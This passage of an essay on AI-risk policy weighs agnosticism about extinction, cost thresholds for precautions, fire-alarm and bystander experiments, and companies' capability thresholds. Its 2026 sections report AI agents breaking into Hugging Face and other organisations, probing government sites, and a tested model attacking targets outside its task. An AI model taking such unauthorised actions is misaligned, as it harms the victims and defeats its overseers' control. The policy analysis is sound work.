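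Alexander was replying to Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario, including extinction, unlikely. He also thinks that people who argue about the distant future for long enough become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt.

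Cowen favours going ahead with AI while addressing the danger. He supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He thinks the long period of American security and slow technological change is ending anyway, so society should at least get the benefits of AI. He also fears that China would take the lead if America waited. In the podcast described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he adds that people worried about extinction have not made a convincing case, and are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a very uncertain risk.

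Alexander is right that agnosticism does not make extinction unlikely. Agnosticism also undermines Cowen's own prediction that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad, since that prediction requires some of the foresight he says nobody has. But Alexander goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone who knew nothing about AI would then have to give 50 per cent both to extinction by 2050 and to extinction by 2100, which would imply that there was no chance of extinction between those dates. Alexander's own estimate of 33 per cent has to rest on arguments about AI, and so would a much lower one.

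His objection also does not answer Cowen's point about alternatives. If a halt in one country only handed the lead to a less careful country, it would be a bad policy even if the danger were great. But that is an argument against a halt, and most precautions do not require one.

### Which measures a sceptic could accept

Someone who distrusts every estimate of the danger can still work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, much less than American regulators do, and that a measure would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. If it costs $1 trillion, the risk has to be above 1.25 per cent.

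Both medians from the 2022 tournament are far above the first threshold, so superforecasters and AI experts could agree on the cheap measure without settling their differences. The second threshold lies between the two medians, so their disagreement matters for the expensive measure. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a much better objection to expensive measures than to cheap ones. The thresholds also depend on how well the measures work. If each removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the cheap one would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1 in 800, and the expensive one would never be worthwhile.

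Option value adds a second test, which is how easily people could undo the measure if it proved to be a mistake. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost | How easily people could undo it | Could a sceptic accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of what AI models can do | Low | Easily | Yes, since tests also expose hype |
| Better computer security and monitoring of epidemics | Moderate | Easily | Yes, since both are useful without advanced AI |
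| Research on controlling AI systems | Low to moderate | Easily, apart from the money spent | Yes, on a modest scale |
| Licences for developers of the largest models | Moderate to high | With difficulty, if licensed firms defend the system | Only with good evidence of danger |
| Limits on publishing the most capable models | High for small firms and outside researchers | Easily | Only for models with proven dangerous abilities |
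| A worldwide halt to AI development | Very high | With difficulty, after years of lost work | Probably not |

Sceptics have their own reasons to want independent tests and better security. Tests would show whether companies are exaggerating what their AI can do, and better security protects people from ordinary criminals. *AI as Normal Technology* places a similar emphasis on resilience. The case for research on control is weaker because it depends on early work having a fair chance of applying to later systems, but a small programme would waste little money if it failed.

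Doing nothing can be harder to reverse than acting. A government that limits the publication of an AI model can lift the limit a year later, but nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The limit still has drawbacks while it lasts, and a sceptic who thinks the model harmless will see no reason to accept them.

The ten-year ban seemed harmful because it would delay advanced AI that was going to save a million lives a year. A sceptic who thinks AI will do far less than its promoters promise must lower that figure as well as her estimate of the danger. She can still object that a ban would restrict freedom or useful products that already exist, but not that it would delay medical breakthroughs she does not expect.

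## Can preparation wait for a clear warning?

Many moderate sceptics accept that society may have to prepare for advanced AI one day. They would do little now, watch how AI develops, and act when the signs are clear. Since they intend to watch, this is not complacency, and people treat many other dangers the same way. Families on a hurricane coast, for example, wait for a storm warning before they board up their windows.

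Waiting works for hurricanes because a good deal is in place before the storm. A plan to wait for a warning about AI would need the same things:

- a sign that people have agreed on beforehand
- a test that detects it
- enough time after the sign to finish the response
- someone with a duty to act

### How early the alarm would have to go off

People can wait for a hurricane warning before boarding up their houses because the hurricane takes days to arrive and the work takes hours. With AI, the time available depends on how fast the systems are improving. Suppose the danger begins when AI's time horizon reaches some length L, the horizon doubles every D months, and the response takes T months. The warning then has to come by the time the horizon reaches L / 2^(T/D).

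| Time the response takes | Alarm level if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Alarm level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1/1.7 of the dangerous level | 1/1.3 |
| 1 year | 1/8 | 1/3.3 |
| 3 years | 1/512 | 1/35 |
| 10 years | about 1/1,000,000,000 | about 1/145,000 |

If the dangerous level were 2,000 hours, a response that takes a year would have to start at 250 hours on the faster trend. A response that takes ten years would have to start when AI could manage only tasks that take a person less than a hundredth of a second. No trend is likely to stay that steady for ten years, but the table still shows which measures can wait. A company can wait for a sign of danger before restricting access to a model, because it can do so within weeks, but work on safeguards with a long lead time has to start before that sign appears.

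The test also has to be accurate enough to trigger the warning at the right time. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, a warning set to trigger at 12 hours could come about five months too early or ten months too late.

### Students in a smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky argues in his 2017 essay on fire alarms that people will never agree on the warning sign. He starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and others sat with two actors instructed to ignore the smoke.

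Seventy-five per cent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with the actors. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups of three (38 per cent). If each member of a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have reported it 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

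Groups were slower to notice the smoke as well. According to a textbook hosted by Central New Mexico Community College, students who were alone noticed it in about 5 seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20. Students who did nothing said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a truth gas. Almost all of the students who did nothing denied that the others in the room had affected them.

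Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened. Each student stays calm while glancing at the others, sees that they are calm too, and concludes that nothing is wrong. He thinks a fire alarm solves this problem because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. On this view, people respond more readily to alarms than to smoke, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire.

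He expects no such moment for AI, because critics can always say that an impressive result only shows the task was easier than people thought. He gathers from articles by leading researchers that they will believe AGI is imminent when they can see how to build it, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when an AI seems really intelligent in conversation. He thinks an AI that seemed that intelligent would already be an AGI.

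He seems to have been wrong about conversation. Judges in Jones and Bergen's test usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human, yet few experts call it an AGI. But experts kept disagreeing about how close AGI was, as he had predicted.

The blog post *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* defines a fire alarm, or clear warning, roughly as something that makes 90 per cent of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who writes about AI, sounded at the time. Such an event would be easy to recognise afterwards, but because the definition depends on how researchers react, they can't use it to decide when to react.

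### Do alarms and crowds work that way?

In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) repeated the experiment with a real alarm. They gave 150 people a dull picture-matching task, half of them in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Ten minutes later a fire alarm sounded. Some participants were alone, while others had a companion, either an actor or a computer-generated figure.

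| Companion | Participants who left |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 50 |
| One who walked out | 38 of 50 |
| One who ignored the alarm | 9 of 50 |

Contrary to Yudkowsky's account, the alarm did not free people from one another's influence. Nearly half of those who were alone stayed, and so did most of those whose companion ignored the alarm. People were much more likely to leave if their companion walked out. The passive companion had less effect in the virtual room, where people also left less often overall.

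Most other research in this field is about helping strangers. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, reports that a 1981 review found people were more likely to help when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer and colleagues (2011), combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous.

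An experiment described by the British Psychological Society shows how large that difference can be. Participants saw a man start to attack a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those with company. When he was large and brutal, 44 per cent of those who were alone helped, compared with 40 per cent of those with company.

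These results give some support to the plan to wait, because they suggest that groups are passive mainly when they doubt there is any danger. If the danger from AI became as plain as a large man attacking somebody, people might well act. But the results don't show whether it would become plain early enough, and experiments that last a few minutes are weak evidence about what governments do over several years.

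### Acting without an alarm

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) disputes the importance of fire alarms altogether. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. The professor who ran it told her that the participants were genuine but that his team had never written it up. She also cites the 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. By some accounts, diners had wanted to finish their meals or pay the bill before leaving.

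Grace thinks that when people do leave during an alarm, it is often because someone in authority has told them to. In another filmed experiment, people who had sat through an alarm got up quickly when a fire warden in a vest told them to go. A university official doesn't look frightened for writing evacuation rules months in advance, and students don't look frightened for following them.

Her main argument is that societies usually respond to danger without any single alarm. A few people worry early and put up with some ridicule, evidence builds up, and others find it easier to join them. Two of her examples went fairly well:

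- **The ozone layer:** Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. The US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, several countries restricted the gases, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty.
- **Genetic engineering:** A few biologists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to hold off on some of them, a conference at Asilomar in California proposed rules in 1975, and the main American funder of medical research issued guidelines a year later.

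Both examples show that people can act on disputed evidence. But the ozone treaty took 13 years, which was tolerable because the damage built up slowly. The biologists moved much faster, partly because there were few laboratories and most depended on public money, so the funder could enforce its rules. AI is changing faster than the ozone layer did, and the companies developing it do not depend on grants.

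Grace is also unsure that the students in groups were the ones making a mistake. People who are alone may be too anxious, and a group has more observers and more information. She still suspects that embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be. She advises correcting for that bias and judging the evidence as it comes, rather than rushing to act because no alarm will ever sound.

A sceptic could quote much of this in favour of waiting, but Grace herself writes in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people are, and suspects that society will act together too late.

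### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Grace suggests that anyone who thinks alarms matter should build one, by choosing a measurable level of ability and getting people with authority to agree beforehand on what to do when AI reaches it. The leading AI companies have tried something like this.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each danger the company tracks. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

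Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter security for models with more dangerous abilities. The company promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

It is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution. Responding to an early warning requires acting before the danger is certain, as both companies did.

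On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had Critical ability in computer security, the top level on OpenAI's scale. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

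The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its controls and hold some abilities back. But less than four weeks passed between the first announcement and the release, and OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were good enough. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Astra. With OpenAI's protective filters switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier model. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, which was too late for outsiders to use them in arguing about the release.

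Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause. Under a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

The reason was competition. If one of several equally advanced companies stops, the others carry on, and the most cautious developer loses its influence over what happens next. This is a serious argument, and a company that admits it will not stop alone is at least being candid. But suppose every leading developer adopted the same condition. In a close race none would have a significant lead, so none would pause, however alarming the test results were. To solve this problem, companies would need an agreement among themselves or a law that applied to all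 of them.

### The warnings of 2026

The incidents of 2026 partly test whether people act on warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations since April during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had probed American government websites. None of these systems was advanced AI, but they had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations.

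The companies were slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, about three months after the earliest one.

Once they knew, both companies took steps that would have seemed unlikely a year earlier.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
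| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic pauses outside security tests and some riskier training | Announced 31 August | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company | From 12 September | The companies |
| OpenAI pauses other training and much other work with its most capable models | By 25 September | OpenAI |
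| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | OpenAI |
| Six companies sign a White House accord | 29 September | Nobody |

OpenAI may have become faster at responding. It announced its August pause 29 days after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents. The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an incident on 20 September, which would mean OpenAI responded within five days, but the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government websites, which had happened over the summer. It is unclear how much work stopped. OpenAI's researchers were still using its AI heavily in October, so either the pause was short or much of the work continued during it.

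Yudkowsky predicted that heads of leading AI laboratories would still be mocking such fears shortly before AGI arrived. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Grace's account fits these events better, since one executive spoke up and another found it easier to follow. Jacob Coxon had also left Anthropic with a public warning, and recent former employees of AI companies testified to the New York City Council on 5 October.

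Others saw the same events and were not persuaded. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety concerns. According to Axios, Donald Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. After the attack on Hugging Face, Newport still called superintelligence a fairy tale. People agreed that the attack had happened but not on what it was a sign of, which is the kind of disagreement Yudkowsky expected.

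Trump signed the accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force. New York's law on the most advanced models will be legally binding, but only from January 2027, and the state adopted it before the summer's incidents.

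The warnings led to action within weeks, which is quick compared with the ozone treaty. But the action came after the break-ins, and nearly all of it depended on companies that could change their minds. These warnings were also unusually easy to act on, because each had an identifiable victim and the damage was limited. A plan to learn from accidents works only if the first serious one leaves time to respond.

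### What a binding trigger would cost a sceptic

The weakest part of the plan to wait is therefore the duty to act on a warning. Sceptics have less reason than other people to oppose a law that creates this duty. Suppose that once AI reached a certain level of ability, a law required developers to stop until an independent auditor had approved their safeguards, and that stopping would cost $100 billion. Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance of AI reaching that level within ten years should put the law's expected cost at $60 billion, while a sceptic who sees a 5 per cent chance should put it at $5 billion.

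The sceptic must also account for false alarms. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a faulty test would trigger the law when AI had not reached the level, her expected cost rises by 0.95 × 0.10 × $100 billion, or $9.5 billion. Most of her expected cost would then come from false alarms, and several well-known AI tests have had serious faults. She would be right to insist on a better test, and perhaps on two independent results before the law applied. But if she opposes any binding trigger, however good the test, she has to explain what would make her act when the signs are clear.
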